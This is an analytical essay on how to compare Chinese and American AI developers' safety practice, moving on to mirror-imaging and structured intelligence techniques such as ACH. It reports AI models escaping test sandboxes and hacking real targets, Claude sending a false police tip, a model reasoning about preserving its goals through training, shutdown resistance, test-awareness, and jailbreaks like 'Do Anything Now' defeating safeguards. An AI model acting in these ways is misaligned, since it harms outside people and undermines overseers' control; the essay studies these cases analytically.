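| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even when testers used a jailbreak |
| 10 tasks that involved building a working cyberattack | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |
| 31 publicly known hijacking attacks | Never hijacked |
| New hijacking attacks designed for each model | Held out longer than other open models, but not as long as closed American ones |

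Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. But it was much less capable than the best American models. When tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the program, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. So its weak safeguards mattered less in July than they would in a stronger model, such as K3.1 Pro.

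DeepSeek's safeguards have performed particularly badly. In May 2026, the safety organisation FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Its *Security Stress Test* found that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A month later, the Singapore firm Neo Research tried a three-year-old jailbreak that tells a model it can "Do Anything Now". According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the jailbreak worked on V4 Pro but failed on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. An analyst who assumed DeepSeek was typical of Chinese developers would therefore have misjudged at least these two competitors.

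CAISI's comparisons are limited as evidence of how hard the companies tried to make their models safe. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, but tested the latest American models as the public gets them, with the companies' extra filters switched on. It acknowledged that it might have got different results from Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, especially on safeguards. Running the downloaded weights is the right way to test what a criminal could do with them. To compare the companies' efforts, CAISI would need to compare open models with each other and online services with each other.

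### What a model's behaviour reveals about its developer

One jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro in FAR.AI's tests was already public. Its inventors had designed it for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4 Pro without any changes. A company with a reasonable testing routine would try known attacks on each new model before releasing it. DeepSeek either did not try this one or knew that it worked and released the model anyway, and both would be poor practice. This failure is therefore better evidence about DeepSeek's practices than a high failure rate against new attacks.

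GLM-5.2's results are harder to interpret. It refused requests that sounded malicious but never refused to build an attack when the wording was neutral. Zhipu may have trained it to react to alarming words and neglected the actual danger, or it may have wanted the model to help security teams, who build attacks to find out whether a flaw is serious. An American company could face the same choice.

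Good behaviour can also be misleading. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A Chinese company that trains its model on an American model's answers may also copy the refusals, which would make its model behave more safely than the company's own safety work would explain. The committee also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. That is a reason for better tests, but an analyst who treats every good result as a sign of something hidden will repeat the mistake that American agencies made about Iraq.

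A model's unsettling behaviour is often weak evidence that its developer was careless. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in October 2026 in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that Zhipu's model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model could preserve bad goals in the same way. No developer fully controls how its models reason, so the finding is stronger evidence of a general problem with current training methods than of carelessness at Zhipu.

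Neo Research also measured how readily models notice that someone is testing them, because a model could behave well only when it thinks people are watching. MEXC reported that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, at nearly 80%, compared with 60% for Kimi K2.6 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A worrying score is not necessarily a sign of negligence. Anthropic's was the most worrying of the three, yet Neo Research's co-founder, Clement Neo, thought Western laboratories had invested more in alignment research. A more capable model may simply be better at spotting a test.

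### The same lapse in two countries

In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment where researchers were testing its hacking ability. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributed the escape to a configuration flaw that let the model reach the internet, and recorded no direct harm. Moonshot, which built the model, does not seem to have built the sandbox.

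American developers had the same trouble at about the same time. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say* reported that models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all escaped from test environments in the preceding weeks and ended up hacking real targets. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) recalled the best-known case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

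Anthropic then published a longer list of its own lapses in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, and later called the company's two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

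A simple check for the fundamental attribution error is to swap the names. If a Chinese company's model had sent false murder tips to American police and the company had taken two months to report it, many Americans would have called the company reckless, and some would have suspected that it acted on purpose. When an American company does this, Americans are more likely to talk about how hard it is to contain a capable agent. That is a good explanation, and it also applies to Kimi K3. If K3's escape shows that Moonshot is careless by nature, the false police tip is stronger evidence against Anthropic, because Anthropic was running the tests and the model affected people outside the company.

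An analyst can apply one standard to both companies and still fairly give Anthropic more credit. Anthropic investigated its lapses, published them and changed its practice, which are real precautions. Frontier Security, an American firm, disclosed K3's escape, and Moonshot has published no comparable investigation. But Chinese companies have stronger reasons to keep bad news private, so Moonshot might have made changes without announcing them.

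Counting incidents would mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's report adds several to the American total, while a company that didn't look for incidents or didn't publish them would add none. Someone who ranked countries by known escapes would reward secrecy and might conclude that Chinese laboratories are safer. It is better to compare how developers respond to lapses they know about, when outsiders can find that out.

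### Weaker practice and indifference

The strongest evidence that Chinese practice is weaker concerns resistance to misuse. CAISI found that Chinese models answered dangerous biology questions more often than American ones did, and FAR.AI found that DeepSeek had released a model with a publicly known weakness. Chinese government checks for dangerous capabilities also look weaker than American ones, at least from outside. Chinese companies probably publish less about safety too, although the SemiAnalysis count had no American figure for comparison.

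The evidence does not support ranking American and Chinese developers on loss of control. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model sometimes resisted shutdown, but American models have done similar things in tests, and few people have run the same tests on both countries' latest models. Outsiders also know too little about what Chinese companies test in private, and DeepSeek's failures do not show that Alibaba's or Moonshot's models would fail too.

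Clearly weaker safety practice can have causes other than indifference. Martin Chorzempa thinks Chinese laboratories expect American ones to solve the hard problems of alignment, which would give them a reason to spend their own money elsewhere. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested another explanation. Thorbecke reported that he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers Americans were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". His remark is not reassuring, but it treats the risks as real and still to come.

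Other Chinese developers have been more direct. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is a co-author of a company paper that warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that making self-improving AI safe will take international cooperation. Statements like these are easy to make, so conduct is a better guide. In autumn 2026, besides Moonshot's cut and DeepSeek's commissioned tests, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of the most serious risks. Thorbecke called Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to do so.

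If Chinese developers did little about safety because they were behind, they should do more as their models become dangerous, and this is roughly what happened. Indifferent companies might have made some of the same changes under pressure from regulators and customers, and outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart. Either way, the companies changed their practice when their circumstances changed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing will make them take precautions.

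The best response to weak safety practice also depends on the reason for it. If a company lacks experience or staff, foreign researchers can help by sharing tests and reporting flaws, but an indifferent company would need a regulator or a large customer to force it to improve. The jailbreak that FAR.AI used on V4 Pro is public, so anyone can easily check which explanation fits DeepSeek by trying it on later models and seeing whether the company has fixed the problem.

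## How do rivals read Western AI safety, and can contact correct misreadings?

Chinese officials and researchers also have to judge foreign AI developers from incomplete evidence. In September 2026 they had to interpret a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called on the industry to improve its models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it now helped to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

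The plan had three steps. First, Anthropic committed immediately to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that everyone was complying.

Amodei thought global pacing would need China's cooperation, but he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" and wanted Washington to keep withholding advanced chips from China. On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).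 The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China.

### Why the Chinese reading is plausible

The Global Times argues that Americans talk about AI safety to justify holding China back. People who believe this can cite a good deal of evidence from America. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Tarun Chhabra, who helped establish those controls as a White House official, later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic also refuses to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based.

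Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, thought Beijing would ask what safety cooperation could look like if Washington also restricted China's computing power. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

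Some Western readers had a similar reaction to Amodei's writing. In June 2026 The Decoder, an AI news site, described an earlier essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

Other Chinese sceptics doubt the danger of AI more than the motives behind calls for AI safety. Lily Kuo's article in The Straits Times, *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), suggested that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. But that would work only while the system was still running on machines in China.

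### What the Chinese reading misses

The request for chip controls is little evidence of whether Amodei is sincere. Someone who feared both runaway AI and a Chinese lead would ask for a slowdown and chip controls together, but so would someone who cared only about beating China and wanted a respectable excuse. The demands on American companies are better evidence, because a person looking for an excuse would not need to let evaluators into their own company. Anthropic has since begun working with some evaluators. A sceptic could still answer that strict rules suit a company that is already ahead.

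The Chinese reading also treats Americans as a single actor. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Nvidia, the country's leading chipmaker, wants to sell chips to China and has called export controls "misguided". Neither position fits a national strategy of using AI safety to contain China.

Stan reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". Stan also remarked that the ministry had treated a personal blog post as White House policy. The ministry may have been mirror-imaging, since a Chinese executive would probably not publish such a plan without official approval. But an Associated Press story carried by ABC News instead linked the ministry's comments to an accusation by US security agencies that Chinese developers had extracted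 capabilities from American models. If the Associated Press was right, the ministry was responding to the American government.

Amodei's motives also don't determine whether the danger is real. On the day Guo spoke of fearmongering, China's standards committee published its examples of models that deceive testers and refuse to shut down. Some Chinese experts distrust Anthropic but share its worries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, for instance, pointed out in the Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Three months earlier, Xiao had written that many experts in both countries had similar concerns about AI, and that some risks were too large for any country to handle alone.

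### Matching hostile pictures

Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Russian-speaking American psychologist, found similar suspicion when he travelled in the Soviet Union during the Cold War and talked to ordinary people. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he reported that their picture of America closely matched Americans' picture of the Soviet Union. Each side thought the other was the aggressor and could not be trusted. Each also thought the other's government exploited and deceived its people, that most of those people did not really support it, and that its policies verged on madness.

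In one of Bronfenbrenner's examples, American schoolchildren saw photographs of Soviet roads lined with young trees. When a teacher asked why the trees were there, the children suggested that the trees hid what lay beyond the road or made work for prisoners. They thought American roads had trees for shade.

Bronfenbrenner's "mirror image" is almost the opposite of mirror-imaging, despite the similar name. In mirror-imaging, an analyst assumes that the other side is like their own. In Bronfenbrenner's account, Americans and Russians each assumed that the other side was very different, and they described the difference in the same way.

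Informal conversations in a police state are weak evidence of what people privately thought, and two pictures can match without both being false. But the pattern has a close parallel in AI. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation. Doug Kelly, who runs a Meta-funded advocacy group, responded that Chinese propaganda was trying to convince Americans to stop building data centres, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Months later, the Global Times made the reverse accusation, treating a call for caution as an American plot to slow China.

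### What Chinese military writers say about America

Chinese specialists have also written about American AI with admiration. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, reviewed every article in China's largest academic database whose title contained both "intelligent" and "military". The 140 articles, published from 1988 to 2022, were mostly by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The study also used software to count how often words appeared in them.

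Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined. Chinese interest in the subject was minimal until 2015. It grew after Washington announced its "Third Offset" strategy in late 2014, which many Chinese strategists saw as a plan to use AI to keep America's military lead. It grew again in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading player of the board game Go. AlphaGo had no military purpose, but the most cited article in the sample was about its military potential.

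The Chinese writers mostly thought their country was behind and had to catch up, and they studied American plans as models to copy. Meanwhile, a popular story in Washington was that China had already overtaken America. People in both countries were calling for more speed because they believed the other was ahead or soon would be.

The study has some limits as evidence about AI safety. Searching for titles about military AI will mostly find people who think the subject is important, and word counts measure attention better than opinion. The articles were public and did not state official policy, and the sample ended in 2022. Only a few urged caution. Two writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", a worry more about military effectiveness than about losing control of AI.

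The study suggested that America could spread good safety norms, since Chinese strategists watch it so closely. That is possible, but the study documented copying of strategies and plans for developing AI, and a military that copies a rival's weapons programme may not copy its safeguards.

### Who gains from each picture

A Chinese defence engineer who writes that China must catch up is also arguing for more funding. The study opened with such a quotation from an employee of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics.

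Transformer collected American examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while winning large defence contracts. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

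Other people gain from a reassuring picture of China. Nvidia loses sales when people fear China, and anyone who organises talks with Chinese experts needs those experts to seem worth talking to. Transformer is also connected to the dispute through its main funder, which it disclosed had funded two research organisations that seem to have influenced the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China.

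These people may all be sincere, since a company can repeat the true or plausible claims that help it and fund people who already believe them. A claim that benefits the speaker is weak evidence, because the speaker would probably make it whether or not it was true. It would be more informative if Nvidia warned that Chinese laboratories were dangerous, or if a company seeking defence contracts said that China was far behind.

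One side's rhetoric can also weaken the people on the other side who would prove it wrong. In July 2025 the US government published an AI plan that began by describing a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, and a Chinese participant there said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

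### Jeffrey Ding's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's policy paper on China, *2028*, drew a sharp attack from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter. Anthropic had argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules. They already had a large lead in computing power, so their main task was to avoid squandering it, partly by stopping Chinese laboratories from getting restricted chips. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding challenged seven of the paper's assumptions, including these four:

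| Assumption, as Ding described it | Ding's objection |
|---|---|
| AI that transforms the world will arrive within two years | People have been saying this since at least 2017 |
| Armies will use new AI capabilities almost immediately | Electricity took decades to transform armies |
| If Chinese models are nearly as good, China will be better at putting them to use | Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate |
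| A close race discourages responsible development | In one theoretical model, having more competitors sometimes reduces the danger |

The first objection looks weaker than it did in May, because AI has since begun to speed up its own development. The next two are stronger, but they concern how soon AI will change the balance of power, and a model can escape from a laboratory long before any army learns to use it.

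The fourth matters most for judging AI safety practice, and the evidence on it is mixed. Moonshot decides how dangerous a model it may release based on what its competitors have released, which supports Anthropic's view of close races. But Moonshot also removed hacking material from its training data while trying to catch up.

Ding also argued that tighter chip controls would undermine the safety cooperation Anthropic says it wants, though they might still be justified. Anthropic had assumed that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos, the Communist Party would have had it first. Ding thought this was partly valid, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require early disclosure.

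Ding attributed Anthropic's views to religious-style dogma and said other experts stayed silent because many of them worked at Anthropic or hoped to. This may be partly right, but it explains opponents by their character and interests, which don't determine whether their arguments are sound.

### What unofficial talks can do

Meeting is an obvious remedy when rivals misread each other. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). This is a Track 2 dialogue, in which the participants are experts who cannot commit their governments to anything.

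The project has also produced three reports on AI terminology. These are useful groundwork because a word such as *anquan* means both safety and security, and the two sides need to know whether they disagree about a risk or only about what to call it.

Xiao's impression that experts on both sides share similar concerns is first-hand evidence against the idea that nobody in China worries about AI. But people who fear catastrophe are more likely to join talks between the two sides, and organisers have a reason to say the talks are going well. Nobody seems to have measured whether participants judge the other country more accurately afterwards.

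Contact might even encourage mirror-imaging. An American who spends years talking with Tsinghua professors about loss of control could start to assume that engineers at DeepSeek think the same way. Chinese visitors who meet only safety researchers could make the same mistake about American companies.

American and Chinese researchers already have plenty of contact. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. China has held that position since, while official distrust has grown. Co-authors may understand each other well and still have little influence on ministers or newspaper editors.

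### The official dialogue and the incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, and in September they added a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) called these a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

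CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, but many researchers use it for AI far more capable than people. A Chinese official who knew only the researchers' meaning might think the channel was for systems that do not yet exist.

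Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two sides have agreed to the channel, but it is unclear whether it has started operating.

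Talks can reveal which risks the other side raises unprompted, whether it sends engineers or only diplomats, and how it responds to a specific proposal. They can't show whether a laboratory runs the tests its government describes. The officials present may not know, and they would probably know even less about a secret programme.

Checking would require access to the laboratories or some technical means of measurement. Bucknall and colleagues recalled that American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, which helped advance arms control agreements. They thought AI verification methods were also a promising subject for cooperation. Jointly testing whether models can help build weapons is riskier, because the tests could expose national security secrets.

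An incident channel could provide better evidence than ordinary talks, because reporting an accident is embarrassing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government that takes AI risks seriously would report half of its serious incidents, while one that does not would report 10%. An alert would then have a likelihood ratio of 5 and raise a 50% probability that the government is serious to about 83%. If an incident became public and the government had sent no alert, the probability would fall to about 36%. When no incident is known, silence is much harder to interpret, since there may have been nothing to report.

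Governments might also need the channel to explain incidents in a crisis. Xiao warned that they may find it hard to distinguish a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company's systems, Washington could have used the channel to say that nobody had intended it. But an attacker would say the same, so Beijing would have learned little from the message alone. Beijing would have had more reason to believe a warning that arrived before anyone in China had noticed the break-in and included enough technical detail to stop the agents, because an attacker would probably not have sent one.

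## How would structured techniques be applied to a rival's AI programme?

An incident channel may carry no news of an AI programme that a government keeps secret, so analysts would have to judge it from incomplete evidence. Intelligence agencies teach their staff to approach such problems with structured analytic techniques, set procedures that make analysts write down their assumptions, alternatives and evidence so that others can check them. A 2004 American law, passed after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, required agencies to use these techniques (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*). The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents them as help with incomplete information and "the inherent limitations of the human mind".

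Take an imagined secret programme run by the Chinese state. Where does it put most of its safety effort? There are four hypotheses:

- Hidden tests: it tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and publishes nothing.
- Political tests: it mainly tests for forbidden political content and threats to social order.
- Published tests: it tests for roughly what Western laboratories test for, and publishes the results.
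- Little testing: it does not test much for anything.

All the evidence and scores below are invented. Heuer also invented the evidence for his worked example in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, about whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 American bombing of its intelligence headquarters.

### Wording the question

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's, advises analysts to examine the question before they start on the evidence. With practice this takes five to ten minutes. A badly worded question leaves the analyst's bias unchecked. An analyst who asks "Where is the WMD in Iraq?", one of the primer's examples, has already assumed that there is some.

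"Why does the programme neglect alignment?" would assume the recklessness claim, and "How does the programme keep its models aligned?" would assume the likeness claim. The question chosen here has a milder version of this fault, because it assumes that the programme makes some safety effort. The fourth hypothesis partly counters that assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency also suggests reversing a question. Here, a useful companion question is "Which dangers does the programme ignore?", because being unable to answer it shows analysts how little they know about the programme.

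### Key assumptions check

A key assumption is a belief that analysts have accepted as true and based a judgement on, often without noticing. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide to the technique, the check is most useful at the start of a project. It is also worth repeating once a group has worked on a subject long enough to have settled views.

The analysts first write down their current judgement where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgement to hold, and challenge each one. Finally, they keep only the essential premises and note what would overturn them.

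Suppose one analyst believes the programme runs hidden tests and a colleague believes it does little testing. Between them they might produce this list:

| Assumption | Error it can produce | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who understand loss of control will test for it | Likeness | They write about the danger, but have no staff or money for tests |
| Safety staff can keep a system out of use | Likeness | Commanders put a system into use over their objections |
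| Officials use *anquan* as Americans use "safety" | Likeness | The tests they order under that name are all about political content |
| A programme that ran tests would let some results out | Recklessness | An old test report surfaces from a programme that seemed to run none |
| A government in a hurry skips tests | Recklessness | The programme holds back a system that failed one |
| Officials who worry about political content worry about nothing else | Recklessness | One office orders both kinds of test |

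The right-hand column takes the most work to fill in, and some of the analysts who were wrong about Iraq could not have done it. The fourth assumption is the best one to challenge first, because how much the programme's silence counts as evidence depends on it.

The technique mainly targets mirror-imaging, but a team is unlikely to list an assumption that all its members share. People from American AI companies might never write down "testing is the job of a safety team", although in a military programme the testers might be weapons inspectors with a different title and boss. Someone who has worked in a foreign weapons laboratory would be more likely to notice the assumption.

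Analysts can also overcorrect by replacing an assumption with its opposite, for example by moving from "they would let some results out" to "they must be hiding some".

### The eight steps of ACH

Heuer designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter the common habit of picking the answer that seems most likely and then checking only whether the evidence fits it.

Analysts would first list the hypotheses, preferably in a group with different backgrounds. Heuer thought more than seven hypotheses would be hard to manage. He also warned against throwing out a hypothesis that is merely unproven, so the possibility that the rival runs hidden tests stays on the list until there is evidence against it.

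In the second step, the analysts list the evidence and arguments, including their own assumptions and any missing evidence. For each hypothesis, they ask what they should expect to see if it were true. This is also a good time to check sources. For a foreign document, the Defense Intelligence Agency wants analysts to ask who translated it, how good the translator is and what the author wanted. It also recommends judging the information separately from the person who supplied it, since an excellent source can pass on a third-hand story.

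The third step is to put the hypotheses and evidence in a matrix and score one item of evidence at a time against each hypothesis. Here a score of 2 means the item fits the hypothesis very well, and −2 means it conflicts strongly.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Hidden tests | Political tests | Published tests | Little testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's leader says AI must stay under human control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
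| The programme has published no test results | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Its budget includes a large sum for *anquan* testing | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| It orders sealed-off computers for testing agents that might copy themselves | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| A former employee describes a large team that checks political answers, and never heard of any other testing | −2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ministries begin using a system three days after its training ends | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
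| Total of negative scores only | −3 | −2 | −5 | −4 |

The budget gets only −1 under "little testing" because officials don't always spend money on what the budget says.

In the fourth step, the analysts refine the matrix. They move the leader's statement to a separate list because it has the same score in every column and so does not help distinguish between the hypotheses. They may also reword the hypotheses or add new ones. For example, a programme that relies on American laboratories to solve alignment would count as "little testing" here, but it might start testing if American research became unavailable. That possibility could justify adding a fifth hypothesis.

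In the fifth step, the analysts work down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. Heuer's rule is that the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. This version of the technique adds up the negative scores, which puts political tests first with −2 and hidden tests second with −3.

The sixth step is to find out which items the result depends on. The former employee's account gets −2 under "hidden tests" because the analysts assumed that an employee would have heard of another testing team. That is reasonable for an American company where colleagues discuss their work. In a secret programme, managers may keep teams apart, and then the employee's ignorance is almost no evidence against hidden tests. If the analysts assume this, the score rises to 0. The employee would still have heard of published results and did see a large testing team, so the last two columns don't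 change. The total for hidden tests becomes −1, ahead of political tests, which stay at −2.

The ranking of the two leading hypotheses therefore depends on how much one person could have known, and a small mirror-imaging error in a single cell of the matrix reverses it. The analysts can at least try to find out how the programme separates its teams.

The analysts should also consider deception. Heuer advised analysts to put themselves in the place of a foreign deception planner and consider the motive, the means and the cost. A programme could order some computers fairly cheaply to look responsible. If the analysts set the row for that order to zero, the score for political tests improves to −1, while the score for hidden tests stays at −3.

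The seventh step is to report on all the hypotheses. Heuer pointed out that "probably" can mean anything from 55% to 85%, so it is clearer to give figures. The analysts might report a 45% chance of political tests, 35% of hidden tests, 15% of little testing and 5% of published tests, and add that the first two could swap ranks depending on what the former employee could have known. The analysts have to judge these percentages themselves, because the matrix doesn't produce them. The eighth and last step is to say what future events would change the assessment.

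ACH is meant to counter confirmation bias, whichever of the two errors the bias supports. An analyst who is sure that the programme is reckless still has to score every item against the hypothesis of hidden tests. But analysts can put their existing beliefs into the scores, and the total then makes those beliefs look like the result of a calculation. This is a particular danger with a secret programme, because there is so little evidence to score. According to Mandel and colleagues, the US government's guide recommends ACH for problems with a large amount of data. With only five useful rows, one doubtful score can change the answer.

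### The flaw in counting only inconsistency

Mandel and colleagues showed the flaw in the scoring rule with a simple example. On five items of evidence, Hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while Hypothesis B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Four items support A strongly and almost nothing supports B. But the rule counts only negative scores, so A gets −2, B gets −1, and B wins.

The mistake can be large. If each point meant that an item was twice as likely to appear, and the five items were independent, the items together would favour A over B by 64 to 1.

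Heuer gave little weight to positive scores because analysts can find a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. That is a good reason to ignore evidence that fits every hypothesis, but the fourth step has already removed such evidence, and what remains can be informative. For example, the order for sealed-off computers fits hidden tests (a score of 2) much better than published ones (a score of 1), yet both scores count as zero under the rule.

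Mandel and colleagues suspected that the rule came from misapplying Karl Popper's philosophy of science. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but a claim about what one programme does is seldom so easy to refute, because a report that conflicts with it may be mistaken or have another explanation.

Counting only minuses also favours hypotheses that predict very little. The hidden-tests hypothesis is an example, since secrecy can explain almost any missing evidence. An analyst who leans towards the likeness claim could let that hypothesis win simply because nothing contradicts it. An analyst who leans towards the recklessness claim can do much the same by changing "little testing" to "little testing, with a show of concern to fool foreigners". The budget and the computers then no longer conflict with the hypothesis, and its total improves from −4 to −2, level with the political-tests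 hypothesis.

That extra detail should make the hypothesis less probable before any evidence comes in, because a programme is less likely to both neglect testing and stage a deception than to neglect testing. ACH has no set step for this adjustment. Mandel and colleagues objected that nothing in the procedure makes analysts consider prior probabilities. Analysts can add a row for these, since Heuer allowed assumptions to count as evidence, but they have to think of doing so.

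The instructions also don't define "consistent", so one analyst may ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, while another asks how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. A programme that runs mainly political tests almost certainly has a team that checks political answers, but a programme with hidden tests could have such a team too, so finding one doesn't make it almost certain that the tests are mainly political. A British defence handbook tells analysts to ask the first question. Heuer suggested that they could answer it with a probability instead of a plus or minus, which gives the likelihood used in Bayes' rule.

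In the invented matrix, the flaw doesn't change the ranking of the hypotheses. If the analysts leave out the leader's statement and add up all the scores, political tests get 3, hidden tests 2, little testing 0 and published tests −3. But they would have to add up both the minuses alone and all the scores to know that the ranking stays the same. Heuer's book does describe the ranking by minuses as rough, and it leaves the decision to the analyst.

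### Red-team analysis

Many of those scores depend on what Chinese officials would do, and analysts can easily fill them in by imagining what their own colleagues would do. A red team tries to prevent this by reasoning from the rival's position, using the rival's incentives and texts. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Red Team*, a note on Micah Zenko's book of that name, distinguishes this from a "B team", which produces a competing analysis from its own side's point of view. By that definition, the Team B of 1976 was not a red team.

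For the imagined programme, the organisers might give three players the roles of a security minister, a military commander and a chief engineer. The players would read what such people read, including Chen Yixin's essay on AI risks and the Framework from the standards committee TC260. They would then decide what to test before a system goes into use. They would have to justify every decision by pointing to a text or an incentive, and could not argue that "any sensible person would do this".

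The minister, following Chen's list, might fund tests of political content. The commander wants weapons that obey orders and might fund tests for loss of control. The engineer, whose promotion depends on meeting a deadline, might try to cut both kinds of test. None of them gains much by publishing results, unless the government wants foreigners to trust its systems. The exercise therefore gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis that tests are published, but the choice among the other three hypotheses depends on whose preference prevails.

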